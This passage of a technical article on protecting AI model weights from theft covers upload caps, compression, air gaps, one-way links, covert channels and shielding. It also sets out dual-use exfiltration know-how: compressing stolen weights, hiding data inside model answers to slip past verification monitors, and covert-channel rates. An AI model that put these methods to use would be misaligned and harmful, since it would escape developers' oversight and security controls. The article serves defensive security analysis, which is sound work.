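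Marszal counts all three as hackable. An attacker could disable the alarms and freeze the operators' screens on the last normal reading, and the automatic shutdown runs on a programmable computer. Relief valves are a common unhackable safeguard because they open under pressure without electronics, but they cannot stop a runaway reaction.

The solution is an analog copy of the automatic shutdown. A second temperature sensor feeds a circuit whose current varies with the temperature. When the current goes out of range, a relay cuts the power to a valve, which closes. No code runs in this chain, and the valve also closes in a power cut, so the design does well on the questions about settings and failure.

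Other safeguards don't need a device that reacts. Marszal, in *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack*, suggests piping that can withstand more pressure than the pump can produce. Such piping is like a link that cannot go faster, because it won't burst however an attacker runs the pump.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, applies similar thinking to power grids and other infrastructure. Its method, consequence-driven engineering, starts by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network (Idaho National Laboratory, *National Security*). *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020) divides defenses into protections, which make it impossible to cause the harmful outcome by cyber means, and mitigations, which help people detect an attack, contain it or recover from it. Its example of a protection is a float switch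 in a storage tank. When the liquid rises too high, the switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply, regardless of what the pump's computer is doing.

Idaho National Laboratory's more recent work calls measures like these "engineered controls". Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* places them at the "physical and algorithmic levels", which is too broad for sorting because an algorithm runs on a processor that the attacker may control. Conklin's *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation* describes the same measures as non-digital, which is the safer definition.

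The comparison between chemical plants and model weights is limited because a reactor overheats in one place, while weights can leave by any cable or drive. A device that responds to the temperature in that place can prevent the accident however the attacker causes it, but one unhackable control on weights may close only one exit. It is therefore important to specify which exit each claim about a control covers.

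### Common sorting errors

Many sorting errors come from carrying over labels from an older scheme, which divides controls into physical, technical and administrative ones. US federal rules already used this division in the 1970s. It is a sensible way to share out work among facilities staff, engineers and managers, but it doesn't show what enforces a control. It classes both a firewall program and a permanently slow link as technical, and both a concrete wall and a badge-operated door as physical.

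Filing an electronic lock as physical is probably the easiest of these errors to make. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps NIST's headings, so it lists entry vestibules under physical protection. A vestibule is a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another inside. The draft also asks for multi-factor authentication and sensors, which usually means a computer controls the doors. NIST's text also allows guards to control who enters, so the vestibule could be software-dependent or partly procedure-enforced, depending on the design. A sign of the error is that somebody can grant access without going to the door.

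Another error is to file a device with signed firmware as fixed hardware. The device checks a digital signature before accepting new code, which limits who can supply the code but doesn't make the code permanent. An attacker could exploit a mistake in a properly signed version or steal the maker's signing key. The draft standard calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators to confirm that they reject unsigned code. That test is worth doing, but a device that passes it still has updatable firmware, which is assumed to be hostile in the firmware case. A firmware version number or a download page for updates usually reveals this error.

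An approval workflow depends on software, even though people give the approvals. A typical workflow requires two employees to click "approve" before anyone can export the weights, and a program counts the clicks. A hostile program can record approvals that nobody gave. Asking what would physically prevent the export in that case helps avoid mistaking the workflow for a control that people enforce. For sensitive operations that need two people, the draft standard accepts either a workflow or split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a cryptographic key. Hostile software defeats the workflow completely. Split knowledge gives partial protection because no program can supply a missing piece of the key, but once both people enter their pieces into a hostile machine, the attacker has the whole key.

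Sorters also sometimes classify an alarm as a barrier. The first step usually exposes this mistake, because the accurate claim is "somebody will notice the theft", not "the theft cannot happen". In Miller and Freeman's terms, an alarm is a mitigation. It may be well worth having, but it depends on the sensor, the signal path and the responder, and the sorter has to check all three.

A sorter can also be too strict and treat everything electronic as software. The analog shutdown in Marszal's reactor contains a sensor, a transmitter and a relay, but it has no code for an attacker to change. A sorter who marks a control as software-dependent but cannot point to any code it runs has made this error. Many modern relays contain a small processor, so the sorter needs to see the circuit diagram and not rely on the word "relay".

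## Limits on how many bits can leave

An attacker who controls every program in a data center still has to get the weights out of it. If the weights can leave only over a link whose maximum rate no software can raise, stealing them takes at least as long as their size divided by that rate. This limit helps protect weights because they are so large, but it would not protect a password, which could cross the same link in a fraction of a second.

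### How long a theft takes

Four quantities set the minimum time:

time to steal = (parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

Bits per parameter means the number left after the thief compresses the file. The share is 1 if the thief can fill the whole link with stolen data, and lower if some of the traffic must stay genuine.

A model with 2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 32 trillion bits, or four terabytes. Stealing it takes 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network. At 1 megabit per second it takes 370 days, or 23 days if the thief first compresses each parameter to a single bit. The times in the table are for a thief who can use the whole link.

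| Bits per parameter | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 hours | 370 days |
| 4 | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 1 | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| 0.1 | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |

### Greenblatt's proposal

Most current discussion of the idea goes back to a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt has since said that people had invented the idea independently many times and that the post mainly popularized it. The post's main argument was that a developer might set the upload cap low enough to stop a theft and still sell access to the model.

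Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for using a training budget most efficiently, calls for about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a 2-trillion-parameter model would train on 40 trillion tokens. Greenblatt expects a company's best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer, since a company with more demand than that should train a better model. Many of those tokens are customer inputs, which never need to leave. The data that has to leave over the model's lifetime would then be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and possibly about the same size.

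A developer can shrink that data further with a second, weaker model. In Greenblatt's design, an inner data center holds the strong model, and an outer one deals with customers. Both hold a copy of a weak model whose theft would matter little. The weak model predicts each next token of the strong model's answer, and the inner site uses arithmetic coding to send only enough bits to correct the predictions. A correction takes one bit if the weak model gave the right token a probability of 50 percent, and about 0.014 bits if it gave 99 percent.

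Greenblatt's worked example imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights, but at 1 bit per token they would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. In a small experiment for the post, Fabien Roger trained a small model to imitate a larger one and got below 1 bit per token, but Redwood Research thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures.

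Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat the site's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defense, though without strong guarantees. These are one person's guesses, and Greenblatt acknowledged not being a security expert.

In a later comment, Greenblatt found the strategy somewhat less compelling because companies had turned to smaller models that reason at length. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had only about 100 billion parameters. The change weakens the strategy less than it seems to, because customers don't usually need the reasoning, so it doesn't have to be sent out. The largest models have also kept growing. A reader's comment on Rinberg's *text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) cites Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters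 for Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5.

### How small a thief can make the weights

Developers already compress models to make them run faster, but their compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much more compression this allows.

The researchers cut each layer's weights into short groups and used clustering to find a limited set of typical groups. They then replaced each group with the number of its closest match, and repeated the process up to four times on the remaining error. After the theft, the thief uses the numbers to look up the typical groups, rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little more.

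Before compression, Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent. After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and repair, it scored 54.9 percent, and at 0.58 bits it scored 48.4 percent. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. Random weights given the same repair scored 25.6 percent, so nearly all of the ability came from the compressed file.

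A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5 percent to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits and to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues gave it only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the loss may come from the short repair rather than the larger size. A well-funded thief would run a longer repair. At 2.26 bits and above, though, the new method barely differed from an existing one, so most of its advantage is below that level.

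The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than the original. The evidence for this is much weaker because the team measured only the average error in the rebuilt weights and never tested whether the model still worked. An average error can look tiny because the weights themselves are small numbers.

Ordinary compression research suggests that one bit per parameter is realistic. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that its method works about as well at 0.8 to 0.9 bits per parameter as at 1.11, without counting any repairs a thief could make. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from theory that the limit is 1.58 bits, the information in a weight that can take three values (log₂ 3). But the theorem concerns what a network can compute with such coarse weights. It offers a defender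 little protection, because a thief needs the coarse weights only in transit and can train the rebuilt weights at full precision afterwards. One bit per parameter is a sensible figure for planning, although nobody has published a test on a model of frontier size.

Compressing the weights can make a theft much faster and more likely to go undetected. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls 200,000 accounts on a service with a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, receives ten pages of text a day through each, and hides stolen data in a tenth of the bits. Under their assumptions, stealing the full 16-bit weights would take about 6,000 days, and stealing a copy 32 times smaller would take 188. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of catching the thief each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. If each account also receives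 one image a day, stealing the compressed copy takes less than four days.

Developers have few ways to stop a thief from compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent. Greenblatt had suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily realign and reuse a single layer, though a whole model was much harder. The rearranging program also runs on the hosts, so an attacker can switch it off under the hostile-software assumption.

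### How small a developer can make the output

Compression also helps the defender, because smaller answers allow a lower cap on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how much a developer could compress answers with three methods.

A raw token takes 16.6 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Arithmetic coding with Mistral-7B, a small public model, cut the text of real conversations between people and chatbots to 18 percent of its raw size. Add-ons for the small model, each trained on one topic, brought this down to 9 percent with the right add-on and 10 percent when a program chose the add-on from the customer's prompt. Customers would receive exactly the text that the strong model wrote, at about 1.7 bits per token.

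A developer who does not need the exact text can compress it further. The researchers asked the strong model to rewrite its answers to math competition problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites to 3 to 4 percent of the original answers' raw size. This works well for a problem with one correct answer, but a student who wanted the explanation would lose some of it.

The 10 bits in the title come from a version of Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner site, at one bit each, because the site can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions.

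When Haiku could put questions to Opus, it corrected 23 to 72 percent of its failures on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones, counting only problems that Opus could solve. These figures overstate how well the method works. The 72 percent comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Opus was shown the correct solution before it answered. Much of the gain also came without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected 19 percent of its failures on a set of school math problems, compared with 23 percent with Opus's help. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 percent. Exact compression is the only one of the three methods that a developer could rely on for general service today, but it requires both copies of the weak model to compute identical probabilities, and small rounding differences between chips can garble a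 message.

The thief's and the developer's gains from compression nearly cancel. A thief who compresses the weights from 16 bits per parameter to 1 finishes 16 times sooner. A developer who compresses outgoing text to a tenth of its size can set the cap ten times lower, which makes the theft take ten times longer. Brief rewrites of the text could raise the developer's gain to about thirty times. Compression is still worthwhile for the developer because the thief will compress the weights either way.

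### What a capped link can serve

A cap of 1 megabit per second sounds tiny, but text is compact.

| Form of the output | Bits per token of the original answer | Tokens per second at 1 Mbit/s | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 16.6 | 60,000 | 5.2 billion |
| Compressed exactly | 1.7 | 600,000 | 52 billion |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 0.5 | 2 million | 170 billion |

These rates don't include images, audio or the addressing data that networks attach to each message. They are also small compared with what modern chips produce. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) cites speeds of up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model. At that speed, it takes six chips to fill a 1-megabit link with raw text, or sixty if the text is compressed.

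A large public service needs far more. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's interface for developers handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. If a tenth of those are output, the share that the commenter on Rinberg's post thought plausible, the service writes about 53 million tokens a second. With lossless compression, that output needs a link of about 89 megabits per second. A copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model stored at one bit per parameter could leave over that link in just over six hours. Google spreads this traffic across several models and many sites, so no single model has to send all of it, but the gap is large. Rinberg reached a similar result for OpenAI by guessing that it produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about a terabyte. Under a cap set without compression, the model could then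 leave in about one day.

The formula also gives the cap needed for a chosen delay. To make the one-bit theft take a year, the developer has to limit the link to about 63,000 bits per second. At that rate, the link can carry 38,000 tokens of losslessly compressed text per second, or 3.3 billion per day. Rinberg's terabyte is about 500 billion tokens, roughly 150 times what the link can carry in a day.

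These figures all depend on the compressed weights being larger than all the compressed output over the model's useful life. Otherwise, a cap high enough for the legitimate output would also let a thief take the weights within that time. A very large model used by a few hundred researchers is more likely to meet this condition, and most popular chatbots fail it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires other controls where models are not substantially larger than their outputs. A developer can raise the ratio of weights to output by keeping more of the work inside the capped site. If the model writes ten drafts and picks the best, only one has to leave, and researchers at terminals inside the site can read as much output as they like.

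### How much of the link a thief can use

The 23-day estimate assumes that the thief uses the whole capped link. That would leave nothing for customers, who would complain to the company by telephone and social media, which the thief's software in the data center does not control. A reader raised this good objection to Rinberg's post. But a cap has to leave room for busy hours, so some capacity is usually spare. If ordinary traffic averages 60 percent of the cap, the thief can use the other 40 percent without delaying anyone, and the theft takes 58 days instead of 23.

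A thief can also hide data inside genuine answers by steering the model's choice of words. Where two words fit equally well, choosing one or the other conveys a bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate server. A model picks its words using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, a model that hasn't been tampered with should produce nearly the same answer again, and small rounding differences explain most of the exceptions. The server looks for word choices that rounding doesn't explain. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of output usable for hidden data to below 0.5 percent, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower and extends the 23 days to more than 12 years.

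The checking server runs software too, so a sorter should first do the calculation with the share set to 1, then repeat it assuming the server can be trusted. Even a trustworthy server lets some data through. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a defender can run after every response without false alarms accumulating. Within 250 responses, the test missed some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token. At 0.03 bits per token, a one-bit copy of the large model would take 35 years to leave at 60,000 tokens a second, or two weeks at the 53 million tokens a second estimated for Google.

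### What sets the rate

All these times depend on a cap that hostile software cannot raise, so a program on the host cannot enforce it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built limits on traffic between groups of AI chips for a different purpose, to let a country show that it is not secretly training a large model. They call their software version "trivially spoofable", because the party under inspection controls the machines that do the measuring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that hardware could impose such limits with only minor changes to existing technology. They describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow one to the outside.

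A slow link is often limited by its equipment rather than by physics. A fiber-optic cable can carry thousands of times more data than most equipment sends through it. The actual speed depends on the transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back at each end, and on the network chips behind them. Many network chips support several speeds and let software choose one, so a single command may turn a 10-megabit link into a 1-gigabit link. A transceiver with only one possible speed is much better, but its circuits still set the limit, so the limit is hardware-enforced. The sorter then has to check whether the transceiver contains updatable firmware.

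A limit from physics has to come from the channel itself. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved how much a noisy channel can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

Bandwidth here is the range of frequencies the channel passes, in hertz, and the ratio is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. For a channel of 100,000 hertz and a ratio of 1,000, the logarithm is 9.97, which gives about 1 megabit per second. No encoding, including any not yet invented, can reliably exceed this rate, so the limit holds even if an attacker varies the brightness of a light to fit more bits into each flash.

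Telephone modems show both how strong the limit is and how it can be bypassed. Filters in the telephone network restricted a voice line to about 3,100 hertz, which, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2,000, gave it a capacity of about 34,000 bits per second. After decades of engineering, modems that sent data over such lines leveled off at 33,600. Telephone companies then connected the same copper wires to new equipment that did not filter out the higher frequencies, and the wires carried millions of bits per second.

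A developer who wants a Shannon limit should therefore build the filter on purpose, from coils and capacitors, with no code. Capacity depends much more on the frequency range than on the signal's power. In the 100,000-hertz example, doubling the power raises the capacity by only about 10 percent, while doubling the range at the same signal-to-noise ratio doubles it.

Real filters also don't cut off sharply at one frequency. The simplest kind weakens higher frequencies gradually, so an attacker who spread the same power across them optimally could send nearly 3 megabits per second through a filter with a nominal limit of 100,000 hertz. Engineers therefore have to add up the capacity over every frequency that gets through, at the highest power the sending circuit can produce. The cap is then physics-enforced and holds in both cases.

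### When a cap does not help

A cap on outgoing data does little to protect small files. A developer may adapt a public model with an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes, which would take 80 seconds to 27 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second. At the same rate, a complete model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each would take about nine hours. A thief might also use the developer's chips to train a small imitation of the large model, then steal the imitation. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time. Hostile monitoring software could conceal the job, but customers might still notice slower service.

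Keeping several copies of the weights also weakens a cap. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The formula should therefore use the sum of the caps at every site with a copy. With ten sites capped at 1 megabit per second each, leaking the weights takes 2.3 days instead of 23.

A second exit can make the cap irrelevant. If the servers' management controllers connect to an ordinary 1-gigabit network that leads outside, the one-bit copy can leave through it in 33 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a monitor that covered the main network card and the connections inside each machine, and they list the management networks among the channels it didn't cover. Data can also leave through stray signals such as radio waves and sound, though usually much more slowly.

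Finally, a cap only delays a theft. The strongest attackers RAND describes can work on one target for years, so they can wait 23 days for the weights if nobody interrupts the theft. The delay helps most when it outlasts the model's value, or when people can detect the theft without relying on the compromised machines. Greenblatt suggested splitting the light in the outgoing fiber and feeding it to several independently designed counters, each with its own display for staff to read. These counters can show that a link is unexpectedly busy at night, but they can't distinguish stolen weights from answers by how the data looks, because well-compressed data of either kind looks like random noise.

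## Isolation, one-way links and stray signals

The most direct way to close network routes that bypass a capped link is to leave the system unconnected. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between two systems, removes the routes a remote attacker normally uses to copy files.

### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

The claim for isolation is that no data can leave over a network, because nothing connects the system to one. Software cannot create a missing cable, so the claim is physics-enforced and holds in both the host-software and firmware cases.

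The gap must be physical, because hostile software can change a firewall or switch setting. Some operators still call a network isolated when only such a setting separates it from the rest. Wireless hardware poses the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues require equipment in protected rooms to have its wireless capabilities "physically removed or disabled". A server whose Wi-Fi chip is only turned off in the operating system fails this requirement, because an attacker can turn the chip back on.

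Their draft also allows a single air-gapped network to cover several sites connected by encrypted links. The gap surrounds the whole network, and the secrecy of the links depends on the encryption devices at each end. The draft requires at least two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, which helps against a flaw in one product. But in the firmware case, the attacker controls the updatable code in both.

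Data can cross even a complete air gap on portable media, with people, along power lines, or as emanations, which are unintended signals such as radio waves, heat, sound and light.

Removable media have the worst record. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) counts more than 25 reported pieces of malware that targeted highly secured or air-gapped networks. Stuxnet, which attacked nuclear facilities, used infected USB drives among other methods, and Agent.BTZ reportedly reached classified US Defense Department networks in a similar way. Drives can also carry the weights out, so an air gap needs strict rules about who handles the drives.

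An air gap suits training and internal research better than a public service. RAND points out that most uses of frontier models require them to be available online, which limits how far a commercial developer can isolate them.

An air gap may also fail to cut an attacker off from malware that is already inside. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, tested 14 small devices that contained no radio, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone. All of them picked up radio signals through their ordinary circuits. With malicious code running on one board, the researchers sent it data at 1,000 bits per second from 20 meters away, without needing a line of sight. None of the devices was a server, but servers contain similar small controllers. This kind of channel carries no weights out, but an attacker could use it to update the malware or trigger it to start sending.

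### The optical one-way link

An isolated system still needs software updates, training data and questions to answer. A one-way link, often sold as a "data diode", can bring them in without opening a path out.

A circuit on the sending side turns data into flashes from a laser or an LED. An optical fiber carries the flashes to a light sensor on the receiving side, which has no light source. No command can make the receiving side send light without one, so the claim "nothing can travel back over this link" is physics-enforced and holds in both cases.

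The one-way guarantee comes from the missing light source on the receiving side. The transmitter can't provide it, because an LED can also sense light. Staat and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent 18,200 bits per second into a device by aiming a laser at one of its LEDs from 25 meters. Anyone sorting protections should therefore inspect the receiving side's parts. Ordinary network transceivers contain both a light source and a sensor, and some send and receive through the same fiber using two colors, so a single fiber doesn't prove that a link is one-way.

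A one-way link keeps weights in only if it points inward, so that data can enter but not leave. Power plants often point the link outward, so that engineers elsewhere can watch a turbine but nobody outside can send it commands. Weights could leave through an outward link at its full speed.

An inward link is enough as long as nobody outside needs results. A model that answers users also needs an outward channel, and the cap on that channel determines how long a theft takes. The one-way link is still useful because it lets the developer bring data in quickly without creating a fast exit. If the inward connection were an ordinary two-way cable at 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send out the one-bit copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model in 200 seconds.

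Several programs usually run on either side of the one-way optical link. Most network protocols require the receiver to confirm each delivery, which is impossible over such a link. A program on the sending side therefore accepts the file, confirms receipt itself and transmits the file without waiting for a reply, usually with extra data for repairing errors. A program on the receiving side reassembles the file. Other programs may scan the contents for malware.

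An attacker who controls these programs can block, alter or forge any incoming data, but cannot send data back through the fiber. The sorter should list the claims separately.

| Claim about the link | What enforces it | Verdict in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can travel outward over it | The missing light source | Holds |
| Files arrive complete and unaltered | The programs at each end | Fails |
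| Only harmless files get in | The scanning program | Fails |

The last claim is doubtful even if the software works as intended. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but they concede that the best available screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers from hiding harmful content in the data.

The sorter also has to look for connections around the link, such as a management network that the computers at both ends share.

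### Signals that hostile code sends on purpose

Emanations can leak data through covert channels or side channels. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a 2026 review of security for devices that connect to the brain, gives the usual definitions. In a covert channel, an attacker compromises a device and makes it encode data in a physical effect. A side channel leaks data even if nobody has compromised the device.

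Covert channels matter most when the software is assumed to be hostile. Research on them goes back to at least 1998, when Kuhn and Anderson hid data in the radio waves from a video cable, according to *LED-it-GO* (2017). Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University and colleagues have since published many more covert channels. In each, software changes what the machine is doing, and a nearby receiver measures the effect.

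Guri's RAMBO used radio waves from a computer's memory. It sent 1,000 bits per second over 3 meters with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong, and 100 bits per second over 7 meters with no errors. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used sound too high for people to hear, which a smartwatch on an employee's wrist could record. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) signaled by switching USB devices on and off, which is the newest channel and one of the slowest. The paper also collected the rates of many older channels for comparison.

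The last two columns of the table use each channel's highest rate. The weights are the one-bit copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model.

| Year and name | Signal | Receiver | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, SPECTER | USB power | Attached phone, or a camera in view | 0.2 to 1 | 4 minutes | 63,000 years |
| 2025, SmartAttack | Ultrasound | Smartwatch over 6 m away | Up to 50 | 5 seconds | 1,270 years |
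| 2024, RAMBO | Radio from memory | Antenna 3 m away | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 63 years |
| 2023, CASPER | Sound from a built-in speaker | Microphone | Up to 20 | 13 seconds | 3,200 years |
| 2021, MAGNETO | Magnetic field of the processor | Phone | Up to 5 | 51 seconds | 12,700 years |
| 2019, PowerHammer | Current in the power line | Sensor on the line | 10 or 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 63 years |
| 2018, MOSQUITO | Ultrasound | Speakers or headphones | 10 to 166 | 1.5 seconds | 380 years |
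| 2016, USBee | Radio from USB data | Radio receiver | 160 to 640 | 0.4 seconds | 99 years |
| 2015, BitWhisper | Heat | Computer 0.4 m away | 1 to 8 per hour | 32 hours | 29 million years |

An attacker could shorten the 63 years by using many machines at once. A thousand servers sending 1,000 bits per second each would match a 1-megabit link and could transmit the weights in 23 days. This would be hard because the servers would fill dozens of racks, the receivers would have to be within a few meters of them, and each receiver would have to pick out one signal among many similar ones. Guri tested desktop computers rather than a hall full of servers.

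The rates in the table are not an upper limit. *BitJabber*, which Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos published in 2020, also used radio waves from memory and reached up to 300,000 bits per second. At that rate, sending the weights out of a single machine would take 77 days. The laser experiment that Staat and colleagues cite also worked in reverse, with an LED sending data out at about 100,000 bits per second. Any opaque wall blocks that signal, so there is good reason to avoid windows.

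Most covert channels are therefore far too slow to carry weights, and the few fast ones require good reception for months. But at 1,000 bits per second, an add-on of 10 to 200 megabytes for a public model would take only 22 hours to 19 days to send.

Nearly every channel is fast enough to leak a key. This matters whenever an attacker can get encrypted weights, because the attacker then lacks only the key. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, large transfers between sites travel on encrypted drives, so a thief who copied one of those drives would need only the 256-bit key to read it.

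A covert channel also needs a receiver. The attacker can't place one in the building in either case, but may already control a suitable device there. BitWhisper used the temperature sensors of an ordinary computer next to the isolated one, and someone may wear a smartwatch into the building. Many data centers also measure the current to each rack with networked meters. A meter that reports once a second could pass on only a few bits per second, but that is enough to leak a key. The claim "no data can leave this isolated system" is therefore only partly true, because isolation makes bulk theft very slow but small secrets can still get out.

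### Signals that honest computation leaks

Chips emit signals even when nobody has tampered with them. The current in a chip and the electromagnetic field around it vary slightly with the numbers the chip processes. An eavesdropper who knows the inputs can guess a weight, predict how the signal would vary if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with many recordings. The correct guess should match best.

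In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used this method on two small NVIDIA computers of the kind found in cameras and drones. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe on the circuit board near the chip. They recovered 9,564 parameters from an image-recognition network on the Jetson Nano and 316 on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The Jetson Nano attack took ten days of recording, then about six minutes of computing per weight.

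The researchers thought that extracting the whole network was beyond their means but not beyond a state's. At six minutes per parameter, its roughly 5 million parameters would take 57 years to extract on one machine, or three weeks on a thousand. At the same rate, 2 trillion parameters would take 23 million years on one machine, or 23 years on a million.

The method is improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a small network on the Orin Nano. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of recordings or fewer, whereas the earlier attack needed millions. They also aimed an antenna at a desktop graphics card running a language model with 1 billion parameters, and detected traces of individual weights from a meter away through glass.

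The researchers describe attacks from this distance as not yet practical. They assumed that they already knew seven weights in a group of eight and made 2 million recordings to find the last one. In three tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. They also note that a thief who wants a customized version of a public model needs to extract only the add-on, which is far smaller than the model.

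Other attacks recover a network's structure but not its weights. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) did this with 99.91 percent accuracy on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices outside data centers. They too removed the cooling parts and held a probe over the chip. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) had already shown that a magnetic sensor near a graphics chip could reveal much of a network's structure. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) instead targeted the text that a language model reads and writes.

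Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, who also attacked the Edge TPU, write that physical access allows attacks on such devices that are not feasible in data centers. That is true for an outsider, but a bribed technician might have hours alone with a rack. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected their method to extend to large data-center chips, though it would take more resources and possibly several probes per chip. A frontier model is also spread over many chips, so the thief would have to record all of them.

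Hostile code that can read the weights doesn't need a side channel, because it can deliberately transmit the weights much faster. Side channels matter when hardware stops the code from reading the weights but an attacker can get a probe near the chip, so they belong in the separate tests against attackers with physical access.

### Distance, shielding and filters

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of stray signals that reveal information. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its defenses from the rules for buildings and equipment that handle state secrets.

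| Measure | Standard | How engineers rate it | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | TEMPEST zones | How far away an eavesdropper must stay | A receiver inside the boundary |
| Secure room | ICD 705, for rooms that hold intelligence secrets | Unbroken walls, soundproofing grade, alarm response time | New openings for pipes or ducts |
| Shielded rack | NSA 94-106 | Decibels of weakening at each frequency | An open door, a worn seal, a copper cable through the wall |
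| Power conditioning | TEMPEST rules | Decibels of weakening at each frequency | Slow changes in power use |
| Protected cabling | CNSSI 7003 | Strength of the conduit, alarms, inspections | Undetected access to the cable |

Decibels measure how much weaker a signal gets, and every 10 decibels is a tenfold drop in power. In open space, a radio signal loses 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold. It may fade faster indoors. In Guri's RAMBO tests, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 22 decibels between 1 and 7 meters, compared with the 17 expected in open space.

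Distance costs little if the developer owns the land, and no software can reduce it. NATO's equivalent rules grade equipment by whether an eavesdropper could be about 1, 20 or 100 meters away. But distance doesn't protect against a phone in the same room. Staff have to enforce a ban on phones and watches, whereas removing speakers and microphones from the machines, as Guri suggests, stops most sound channels without relying on anyone's behavior.

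A metal enclosure weakens stray signals far more than distance does, and it takes less space. NSA 94-106 calls for about 100 decibels of weakening over most radio frequencies, which cuts the power by a factor of 10 billion. Achieving the same reduction through distance alone would require a 100,000-fold increase. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues say that metal shielding would prevent eavesdropping on chips from afar, though it does not stop someone who can put a probe inside.

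Shielding also limits channels that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a radio signal 1 megahertz wide reaches an antenna outside the rack at 1,000 times the noise power. Shannon's formula then gives these limits.

| Shielding | Most one machine could send | Weights, from one machine | Weights, from 1,000 machines | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million bits per second | 2.3 days | 3.3 minutes | Instantly |
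| 60 decibels | 1,400 bits per second | 44 years | 16 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 80 decibels | 14 bits per second | 4,400 years | 4.4 years | 18 seconds |
| 100 decibels | 0.14 bits per second | 440,000 years | 440 years | 30 minutes |

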